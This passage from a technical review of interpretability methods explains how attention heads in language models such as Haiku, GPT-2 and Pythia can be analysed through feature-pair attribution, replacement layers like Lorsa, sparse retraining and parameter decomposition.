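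The contribution of one head to an edge is its *head loading*. Take a source feature with direction $v_s$ and strength $a_s$ at position $p_s$, and a target feature with direction $v_t$ and strength $a_t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\; A^h_{p_t p_s}\; v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s$$

Summing this over the heads gives the part of the edge that attention carried. The MLP and the residual connection account for the rest. To explain an edge, we pick the heads with the largest loadings and list the terms of their scores for those two positions.

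### Aunt Sally revisited

A small set of heads carries information from "Sally" features at position 6 to the second "Aunt", where it feeds a group of "say Sally" features and the "Sally" output. Kamath and colleagues found that these heads' scores combined two heuristics. One raises the score for any name, and the other raises it for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, they scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" in the heads with high loadings between the two positions, roughly 3–10% of the heads in the model. They did this only when computing the attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. But the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. So the heads needed these features to attend to "Sally", and the more general search for names wasn't enough.

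The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

Kamath and colleagues also looked at how position 6 comes to hold the information that "Aunt" came before it. Nearly all the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" ran through the same heads. The main terms in these heads' scores paired "first name" features at "Sally" with features for a title before a name, which also respond to words like "Mr." In the textbook induction circuit, a previous-token head moves this information by attending one position back, whatever the words are. Ge and colleagues found something close to that in GPT-2 small, where the head's attention to the previous token came from features that collect positional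 information. In Haiku, the listed features are about content, but Kamath and colleagues left position out of the analysis. They expect it to matter when a text has several titled names, since "Sally" should attend to the nearest title.

The prompt also has only one relative. A "name of aunt/uncle" feature doesn't distinguish Aunt Sally from Uncle Bob, so in a text with both, the head would need another pair of features to find the right name.

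A variant of the prompt involves two such pairs. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". One set of terms pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after 'Mary'" in the key. Another pairs "name of aunt/uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak, so the table of scores must have a rank of at least two. If the head compared the two positions along a single pair of directions, a query feature that scored well with one of these key features would also score well with the other. There are also several other kinds of pair, including one between the constant part of the query and general name features in the key.

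Luger and colleagues used the same method on the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In ordinary induction, the corresponding features would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X".

### Choosing an answer

In another prompt, Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B". The earlier graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the list to the output, which doesn't explain why Haiku chose that option.

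The heads that carry this edge respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. This feature pairs with the constant part of the query and with a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model is about to give one. Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering the "correct answer" feature on option B and, in some runs, also raising it on A or C. They concluded that the mechanism was right.

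They explained less about how the model knows that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the war's end in the question. But the connections between positions were lost in error nodes, so the explanation leaves out the step that many readers would most like to understand.

Haiku answers "grand" when prompted in French for the opposite of "petit". The researchers had suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they didn't know what would activate those heads. The attention scores of the relevant heads depended on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku instead predicted "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

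### Checking an answer

Head loadings mattered most in a case where the features alone did not explain the model's answers. Asked for a yes or no, Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features had strong inputs from the word "banana". The input features varied slightly between the prompts, but this did not account for the different answers.

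*Concordance heads* carried the edge in the yellow prompt, and *discordance heads* carried it in the red one. In the concordance heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In the discordance heads, these effects were reversed. Each group of heads then wrote its own signal, for a match or a mismatch, at the colour word.

The researchers tested this on the yellow prompt by adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head was also enough to change an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. One possible reason is that several concordance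 heads check different aspects of a statement, and a "Yes" requires every check to pass. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the answer alone.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the query at "23" contains features for numbers five apart, and these pair with a "5" feature in the key. If the second number is 6, the signs reverse. The evidence here comes from attention patterns and attributions, not from an intervention like the one for bananas. The researchers did not find clear evidence in either case that Haiku first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given. Some of the computation is hidden in error terms, so not finding this step is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

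The eigenvalues of the QK matrix provide support that doesn't depend on the dictionary. They are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. Roughly, positive eigenvalues mean that a vector gets a high score when the head compares it with itself. The eigenvalues stay the same if we change the basis of the queries and keys or rotate the residual stream.

### How to credit a pair

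Suppose a query feature has a strength of 2, a key feature has a strength of 3 and their feature-pair score is 1. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the attention score. Removing either feature lowers the attention score by 6. Removing both also lowers it by 6, even though the effects of the two separate ablations add up to 12.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris deal with this by separating the effect of each part from the effect of the combination. For the product of two independent quantities $x$ and $y$ with averages $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the split is

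$$xy = \mu_x\mu_y + (x-\mu_x)\,\mu_y + \mu_x\,(y-\mu_y) + (x-\mu_x)(y-\mu_y)$$

The second term is the effect of $x$ when $y$ is average, the third is the effect of $y$ when $x$ is average, and the last is the interaction. Dictionary features are absent at most positions, so suppose both averages are 0.1. With $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the four terms are 0.01, 0.19, 0.29 and 5.51. The interaction makes up almost all of the total of 6, and dividing it between the two features would be arbitrary. MacLeod and colleagues warn that not measuring interactions amounts to assuming they are zero.

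When several pairs work in parallel, ablating them one at a time can instead understate their importance. Suppose two pairs each add 6 to the score of one position, and the other thirteen positions have scores of 0. The position gets practically all of the attention. Removing one pair lowers its score to 6, but it still gets 97% of the attention. Removing both leaves it with only 7%. A researcher who removed one pair at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This could easily happen with a prompt like "Aunt Mary Sue", where independent pairs favour the same token. Listing the terms of the score avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how many of them the head could do without.

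### Pair scores change with distance

Rotary position encoding in effect gives a head a different QK matrix at every distance, so two features don't have a single feature-pair score. At a distance of $\Delta$ positions, it is

$$S_{mn}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_p \lVert q_p \rVert\, \lVert k_p \rVert \cos(\varphi_p + \theta_p \Delta)$$

The sum runs over the frequency planes $p$. $q_p$ and $k_p$ are the parts of the two features' query and key in plane $p$, $\varphi_p$ is the angle between them at distance zero, and $\theta_p$ is how far the plane turns per position.

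A pair of features might lie in a single plane and contribute 6 at distance zero. If the plane turns 30° per position, the pair contributes 3 at a distance of two, 0 at three and −6 at six. At a distance of eight, which separates the final "Aunt" from "Sally", it contributes −3. If the plane turns only 1° per position, the pair still contributes 5.94 at that distance. Real pairs are spread over many planes, so the same two features may attract attention at one distance and repel it at another.

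For a single prompt, we know the distance between the two tokens and can use the right value. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotation and say it extends to the common variants. A general table of feature pairs is harder to construct. Liu and Deng's formula for their tables has no rotation, so for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which use rotary encoding, it strictly applies only at distance zero.

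*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* keeps one QK matrix per head by moving the rotation into the residual-stream vectors, so a researcher needs only one singular value decomposition per head. But a feature's direction then changes with its position, so the pair score still depends on distance. Rotation also means that a query feature paired with a constant in the key no longer adds the same amount at every position. Its contribution therefore no longer cancels in the softmax, and it can make the head favour near or distant positions.

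### Learning which pairs matter

In 2024 work on feature pairs, Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries on everything that writes to the residual stream in GPT-2 small, namely the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. This let them identify which layers had written the two features in each term of an attention score. They first explained an output with the attention patterns fixed, then picked the important attention weights, split their scores into feature pairs and traced those features back in turn.

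Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to learn which pairs of features a layer needs. An ordinary SAE uses much of its capacity to represent differences that the softmax removes, such as whether an ignored position has a score of −8 or −12. Wynroe and Sharkey instead trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys to reproduce the layer's attention *patterns*. Multiplying the two sets of decoder directions gave a table $M^h$ for each head, with an entry for each pair of query and key features.

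The largest entries in such a table can mislead. They don't take into account how strong the features usually are, and two features with a high score may never occur in the same text. The model might even place such features close together deliberately, in the sense that training has no reason to keep them apart. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask $\mu^h$ over the table and calculated the scores as

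$$s^h_{ij} = z_i^\top (\mu^h \odot M^h)\, z'_j$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the strengths of the query and key features, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. (The full version also has a bias term.) The training loss rewarded accurate attention patterns and small mask values, so entries that made no difference shrank to zero.

The researchers applied this method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features on each side. Only 14 to 20 features were active per position in each dictionary. The mask kept 25,000 to 51,000 of about 69 million possible entries per layer. Using the reconstructed patterns hardly changed the model's predictions.

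These results are weaker than they look. Between 80% and 95% of the features were dead, and any entry that involves a dead feature can be masked without hurting performance. In layer 10, only 270 query features and 466 key features were live. Among live features, the researchers put the share of masked entries at 80–90%. Removing the attention patterns altogether also did limited damage to GPT-2 small, so recovering most of its performance isn't a demanding test. Many of the features and pairs were hard to interpret.

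Some of the pairs were informative, though. Head 10.0, a name mover, and head 10.7, which suppresses repeated tokens, had the same top pair when they attended to names. The two heads have opposite effects on the names they attend to, so we can't determine a head's function from its feature pairs alone. Other query features were also paired with the same "name" feature, including one for titles that a name should follow. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this may be why GPT-2 has several name movers that look redundant, since each might specialise in a different reason for attending to a name.

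### From one prompt to any text

A pair that explains one prompt may not describe the head in general. Luger and colleagues found that, for the year 1776, the main pair in Haiku's line-width head was "the current token is 776" with "the current token is 1". Such attributions gave no hint of the cut-off at 1986, which the researchers found by trying every year.

Pair scores calculated from the weights don't depend on examples. Liu and Deng used such scores to pick out query specialists and key hubs, and found both at every depth of three models. Each head had only a few, but most heads had different ones, so a feature's role depends on the head. The number of specialists rose and fell every two layers in the Gemma 2 models, which alternate between layers that attend to a local window and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate and showed no such pattern, so the roles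 reflect something about the model's architecture. But sorting features this way doesn't show which pairs matter on a given text.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* separates a head's general habits from its response to a particular text. It is part of an attempt to turn a dictionary into a mathematical proof that a model performs well, on the idea that a better understanding should allow a shorter proof. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the researchers calculated the average activation at each position and trained the dictionary only on the differences from it. Splitting both sides of the score into a mean and a specific part gives four terms:

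| Query | Key | What the term shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Whether the head looks at the whole text or only at the last few tokens |
| Mean | Specific | Which tokens attract attention whatever the query is |
| Specific | Mean | Which queries raise the scores of all positions |
| Specific | Specific | Which combinations of query and key attract attention |

The specific-query, mean-key term is usually almost the same at every position, so the softmax removes most of it, though not all, because the mean key varies with position. The researchers split the specific–specific term into feature pairs. In their example, one pair was much stronger than all the others, and they hope that a short list of pairs will be enough to approximate an attention layer. One plotted example is weak evidence for that, especially given the many parallel pairs in Haiku. They haven't completed the proof for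 attention, which also requires explaining what the heads write.

### Positions that lose the competition

QK attribution explains the score at the position that won, but that position may have won because of the scores elsewhere in the text. A clear example is the head in Haiku that seems to detect places that don't belong together. Given a list of countries, it attends from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only one that isn't European. Luger and colleagues compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. This suggests that the head attends to the foreign place because it gives the other places low scores, rather than because it gives the foreign place a high one. A list of terms for the winning position would therefore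 show little of interest, since the large negative terms are at the positions that lost.

We can include a rival position by splitting a difference. The softmax gives

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}} = s_{ij} - s_{il}$$

so the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights is an exact sum of the terms at $j$ minus the terms at $l$. The difficulty is choosing $l$. In a long text there may be thousands of candidates, and the right one isn't always a word that a reader would think of. Wynroe and Sharkey found a query feature, active on a large share of tokens, that directs several heads to the start of the text, apparently as a way of switching them off. For a head like that, the useful comparison may be with the start token.

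*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* builds a comparison into its method, but only for properties the researcher has chosen beforehand. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including the negative ones, at every position, but they still have to search by hand for those that kept a head from looking there.

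## Units that span several heads: replacement layers and retrained attention

QK attribution explains one head at a time, but many heads helped Haiku complete the Aunt Sally prompt. We couldn't tell from separate lists of feature pairs whether those heads were jointly performing one function. If they were, we would want a unit that spans them. Some researchers have looked for such units by training separate replacement layers, which imitate the original layers using simpler parts. Others have retrained the model itself so that its own heads and weights are easier to use as units.

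### Multitoken transcoders

An ordinary transcoder approximates an MLP, so it works on one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues extended it to attention by letting each feature move between positions. Their multitoken transcoder takes the residual stream entering a layer at every position and predicts what the layer's attention adds to it.

1. An encoder computes the feature's strength at every source position, $a_{jm} = \text{ReLU}(w_m \cdot x_j + b_m)$.
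2. The feature gets its own attention pattern, which is a mixture of the patterns $A^h$ of the layer's original heads:

$$P^m_{ij} = c_{m0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h c_{mh} A^h_{ij}$$

3. This pattern moves the feature to position $i$, where its strength is $z_{im} = \sum_j P^m_{ij}\, a_{jm}$.
4. A decoder adds $z_{im}$ times the feature's output direction to the prediction.

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so $c_{m0}$ lets a feature stay where it is. Training fixes the mixing numbers $c_{mh}$, and they are then the same on every text. Jermyn and colleagues call them the head loading vector. (The head loadings in QK attribution are different, since they measure one edge in one prompt.)

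A mixture of heads can produce an attention pattern that no single head has. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to "Sally" and 0.3 to "visiting", and another gives them 0.1 and 0.3. A feature with loadings of 1 and −1 on these heads has a weight of 0.5 on "Sally" and 0 on "visiting".

The researchers trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features mostly draw on heads already known for induction, and often several of these features have nearly identical loadings. Many features attend to the current token and subtract the previous one, but the researchers don't know why. The transcoders' features did better than single-head units in the group's test of attention superposition.

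They also took features from an SAE and trained the transcoder only to move them. The result was much harder to interpret than features that had jointly learned what to move and how to move it. This suggests that a unit should cover both.

Each feature writes in only one direction, whereas an induction head can copy almost any token. A cluster of features with the same loadings might therefore be one larger unit that writes in many directions. Jermyn and colleagues found that cluster sizes followed a smooth curve, without the division that might be expected between small clusters for skip-trigrams and large ones for copying, so the features give no natural size for a unit. Units may also span layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error.

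Because a multitoken transcoder uses the original heads' attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended where it did. On a multiple-choice prompt, its explanation leaves out how the model chose its answer. The researchers then tried to explain the patterns by pairing each query feature with a single key feature, so that each interacts only with its partner. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of this method's performance, and it couldn't reproduce the patterns well with a small number of active features. They had earlier tried a wide attention layer with many simple heads and its own query and key weights. It produced some recognisable heads, but they couldn't get it to train properly. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

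### Lorsa

He and colleagues successfully trained a layer of that general kind. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads that each read one direction and write one direction. They train it on the original layer's inputs to minimise the squared error between its output and the original layer's. The steps below follow OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from the Fudan University team that developed it.

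1. Each set of query and key weights $g$ produces an attention pattern $A^g$ through the usual softmax.
2. Lorsa head $m$ reads one number at each position, $w_v^m \cdot x_j$.
3. It averages these numbers using the pattern of its set, $z_i^m = \sum_j A^{g(m)}_{ij}\,(w_v^m \cdot x_j)$.
4. At each position, the layer keeps the $K$ largest values of $z_i^m$ and sets the rest to zero.
5. The output is the sum of $z_i^m\, w_o^m$ over the heads that remain.

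He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models, with these sizes per layer:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

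Ideally, each Lorsa head would have its own rank-one QK matrix, so that a single query direction would meet a single key direction. But the imitation got much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Giving every Lorsa head its own full-size query and key weights would take far too many parameters, about 600 million for one Pythia layer, which is nearly four times as many as the whole model has. In Pythia, 64 Lorsa heads share each set of weights, which takes the same number of parameters as giving each head a rank-one QK matrix. He and colleagues suggest that some units may really need several dimensions to determine where to attend, since induction has to match many different tokens. Jermyn and colleagues came to suspect much the same when their one-to-one pairs failed.

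Lorsa heads that share an attention pattern are less independent, and a group of 64 looks a lot like an ordinary head whose output directions switch on and off separately. To check whether Lorsa was just copying the original patterns, the researchers froze its query and key weights at the original values. Lorsa then failed to reproduce 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output. When the weights were trained instead, the figure was 11.2% starting from the original values and 11.3% starting from random ones. Learning new patterns therefore helped, but it reduced the error by only about a tenth.

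### How many units span heads?

The Lorsa preprint of April 2025 states in its main text that about 25% of the units in Pythia-160M span several heads, but an appendix implies that about half do. The appendix attributes each unit's output to the original heads and counts how many heads it takes to reach 90%. One head was enough for about half of the units, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and another eighth needed more. The 25% figure fits this count only if a unit has to draw on at least three heads to count as spanning several.

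A unit can also span heads without superposition. One Lorsa head performs induction for the word "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute about equally to its output. Both are induction heads, so they may be performing the same function in parallel.

### What the Lorsa heads do

The "you" head reads "the current token is 'you'" at the attended position and writes "say 'you'". Its attention score depends mainly on the current token in the query and a record of the preceding token in the key, for words that often come before "you", such as "thank" and "with". We can therefore trace both where it attends and what it writes within one unit, even though the behavior is spread across two original heads. An SAE on the attention output would give us a "say 'you'" feature, but we would still have to explain the attention patterns of both heads.

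Other Lorsa heads perform induction for surnames, for abbreviations or in Italian. Some match known types of attention head, including successor heads and heads that suppress repeated names. The ICLR 2026 version of He and colleagues' paper also reports *subtoken induction heads*, which match characters rather than whole tokens.

GPT-4o was used to compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, with 100 units of each kind per layer of Pythia-160M. It wrote an explanation of each unit from eight texts, then used the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on eight others, half of which strongly activated the unit and half of which were random. One set of comparisons covered where the units were active, and another covered which earlier tokens contributed. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Both methods did worse in later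 layers. Lorsa's units are thus about as easy to describe as SAE features, though the comparisons don't test why a head attends where it does.

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues studied Lorsa heads that are active in arithmetic. For "36+62=", six of them move information about the two numbers to the final position but don't add the numbers. One of the heads for the first number responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The heads for the second number respond to numbers from 38 to 63, numbers from 55 to 99, and numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62.

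Some of the arithmetic heads don't look very atomic, although the paper's abstract describes each one as an atomic operation. One head responds in additions when the second number ends in 4, in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 4, and in divisions only when the second number is exactly 4. So we again have to ask whether a head has several jobs or one abstract job, even for units that read and write a single direction.

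### Replacing the whole model

A Lorsa layer replaces attention, and a transcoder replaces an MLP. According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software package, the Fudan team combined the two in February 2026 in what it calls complete replacement models. These models address a gap in ordinary attribution graphs, which, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, leave out how features change where the heads attend.

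Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with Lorsa heads as nodes. According to Neuronpedia, the released layers have about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active per token. Explaining where a Lorsa head attends still requires splitting its attention score into feature pairs, but there is only one score to split per Lorsa head, instead of one for every original head that contributes to it.

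He and colleagues had already tried to make a toy transformer fully sparse in this way, and they report that this revealed clean circuits that hold across texts. But their early attempts in real models had failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

### Retraining attention to be sparse

Instead of imitating a complicated layer, we could make the layer itself simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this for trained models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They added a gate $G_{ij}$ to every pair of positions in every head, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

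$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad \text{Prob}(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i^\top k_j}}$$

They then continued training to close as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss below a chosen target. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Because the gates act after the softmax, the remaining attention weights needn't sum to one, and a head can attend to no tokens.

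| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Gates open after training | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of these targets. The retrained models give the correct token about 2% and 4% less probability (as a geometric average), and OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. The abstract's claim of no performance loss is therefore nearly right.

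The researchers next looked for the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks, circuits in sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The head counts are more informative because closing the gates removes most edges by design.

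Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to explain. In "The opposite of 'large' is", only 5 heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. On average, each edge of a graph involved 3.4 times fewer heads, and computing a graph's attributions took minutes instead of hours. The five heads still work in parallel, though. The penalty reduces the number of connections between tokens but doesn't require each task to have its own head.

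### Training with almost no weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models from scratch with most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

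Weight sparsity changes which parts of a head can serve as units. The coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary in an ordinary head, but in a weight-sparse head, mixing two of them would usually turn many zero weights into nonzero ones. Sparsity therefore favours particular axes, so a single coordinate can be meaningful.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or a single coordinate and an edge is one nonzero weight.

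1. The first MLP computes two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal in one coordinate of its key and the second in one coordinate of its value.
3. At the end of the string, the query is constant. The head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

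Gao and colleagues found such circuits by fixing as many nodes as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task low. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from ordinary models with the same loss on code. Fixing only a circuit's nodes at their averages instead severely reduced performance.

Even a small circuit doesn't fully describe what its parts do. The two neurons and two attention coordinates at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

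These models are extremely inefficient to train and run. At a fixed total size, sparser models predict text less well. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers couldn't go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

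### Same outputs, different computation

A replacement layer may reproduce the original layer's outputs but compute them differently. Suppose an original head gives "Sally" a weight of 1 and reads a value of 1 there. A replacement could give each of the prompt's fourteen positions a weight of 1/14 and read a value of 14 at "Sally" and 0 elsewhere. The outputs are identical, so Lorsa's training objective is the same for both. The difference would show in a text with two names, where the original might attend to only one and the replacement would add the values from both.

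Multitoken transcoders largely avoid this error because they use the original attention patterns, but for the same reason they can't explain those patterns. Lorsa can explain only the patterns it computes itself, which may differ from the original ones. Starting from the original query and key weights, as OpenMOSS strongly recommends, probably helps keep Lorsa's patterns close to the originals, though the training objective doesn't require it.

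Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy model with a known mechanism and found that they can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which produces the same behaviour by a different mechanism. A Lorsa layer imitates a single layer from that layer's own input, so it can't skip steps between layers in this way.

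The main evidence He et al. give that Lorsa is faithful is that it agrees with other methods. For example, when they measured how much each original head contributes to induction, the two heads behind the "you" unit, 5.0 and 5.7, were among the strongest. Lorsa also makes errors similar to those of SAEs for the same layer, on the same tokens and in similar directions. This could mean that both methods miss the same part of the computation, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that Lorsa is faithful.

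The size of the errors matters too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how well a substitute matches the output it imitates, from replacement, how well the whole model works with the substitutes in place. Lorsa's 11–12% is a reconstruction error, and a replacement test can be much harsher. Barez and colleagues report that when cross-layer transcoders replace all the MLPs, the model's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts, even with the original attention layers. A complete replacement model also imitates attention, which adds another source of error.

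Attribution graphs avoid this by adding each layer's error back in. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, and the error terms can't be interpreted. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes the replacement score, which measures the share of influence from the prompt to the output that bypasses the error terms. Draye and colleagues' transcoders scored above 80%, so up to a fifth of the influence in their graphs may pass through error terms.

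The objection to retraining is that the explanation may be correct but describe a different model from the original. The drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests that sparse post-training changed how GPT-2 copies letters. Draye and colleagues see the drop as evidence that much of the original computation was redundant, but the 9 heads could also be doing something that the 61 never did. This matters less if people use the sparse model in place of the original, which seems realistic because it performs only slightly worse. Weight-sparse models are currently too inefficient to be used this way.

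Gao and colleagues respond to this with *bridges*, which tie a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP. They also train on hybrid runs, in which activations pass from one model to the other partway through, and require these runs to match the dense model's predictions. The two models must therefore agree at every layer, not only at the output. The results so far are preliminary. Gao and colleagues also raise the imitation objection against earlier methods, arguing that the circuits those methods find may partly reflect the chosen abstractions.

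Pruning can introduce errors even when the model itself is sparse. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits on simple language tasks and compared them with the full models. One task is to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The full model uses a head that attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, so the flat pattern from the "Sally" example also occurs in a real model. The head works only because the remaining value nodes respond to little except names.

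Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task in which "is" should follow male names and "when" should follow female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for a similar loss on the real task. In another test, the correct pronoun matched the first of two names, and the two names had opposite genders in every pruning example. A circuit could therefore succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of such prompts right.

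Drori blames the pruning method rather than weight-sparse training. These circuits came from setting the other nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which Drori thinks may give larger but more faithful circuits. Pruning also shrinks the final activations, and the normalisation step then magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can seem to have the effect of many.

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits has passed a stricter test. To detect whether a Python list is nested, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. A longer list dilutes the average, which implies that the model will fail to close long nested lists correctly. The unpruned model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

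## Units in the weights: parameter decomposition

A replacement layer can match the original layer's outputs with a different computation, and a retrained model may no longer compute what the original did. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid both problems by splitting the model's existing weights into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from a team based mainly at Goodfire, points out that transcoders are wider than the layers they replace and often use a different nonlinear function, so they can learn computations that the original layer couldn't represent. Any combination of parts of the original weights is another setting of the same matrices, so it stays within what the layer could represent. The same method works on both attention and MLP matrices, whereas activation-based methods have needed separate designs for attention.

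### Subcomponents and four demands

The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which the researchers call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

The outer product $u_c v_c^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th entry of $u_c$ times the $b$-th entry of $v_c$. A subcomponent computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ from its input $x$ and adds $u_c$ times that number to the output, so $v_c$ is its reading direction and $u_c$ is its writing direction.

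A matrix has endlessly many decompositions of this form. The researchers choose among them with four demands:

1. The subcomponents sum to the original weights.
2. Only a few of them matter on any given input.
3. Those few reproduce the model's output on that input, and so does any larger set that contains them.
4. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

Training satisfies the first requirement by adding a remainder matrix for whatever the subcomponents miss. A penalty keeps this matrix small, and the method treats it as unimportant on every input.

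A separate network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position. A value of 0 means we should be able to remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. Training penalises importance, which pushes most values to 0.

A rank-one subcomponent is fairly simple, but it can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. The researchers saw signs of this, with one mechanism using positive readings and the other negative ones. They therefore added a penalty proportional to $s \log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of positions where a subcomponent matters. This grows slightly faster than $s$, so training favours separating mechanisms that the model uses in different places. Ignoring the constant factor, one subcomponent that matters at eight positions has a penalty of 25.4, while two that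 matter at four positions each have a combined penalty of 18.6.

### Adversarial ablation

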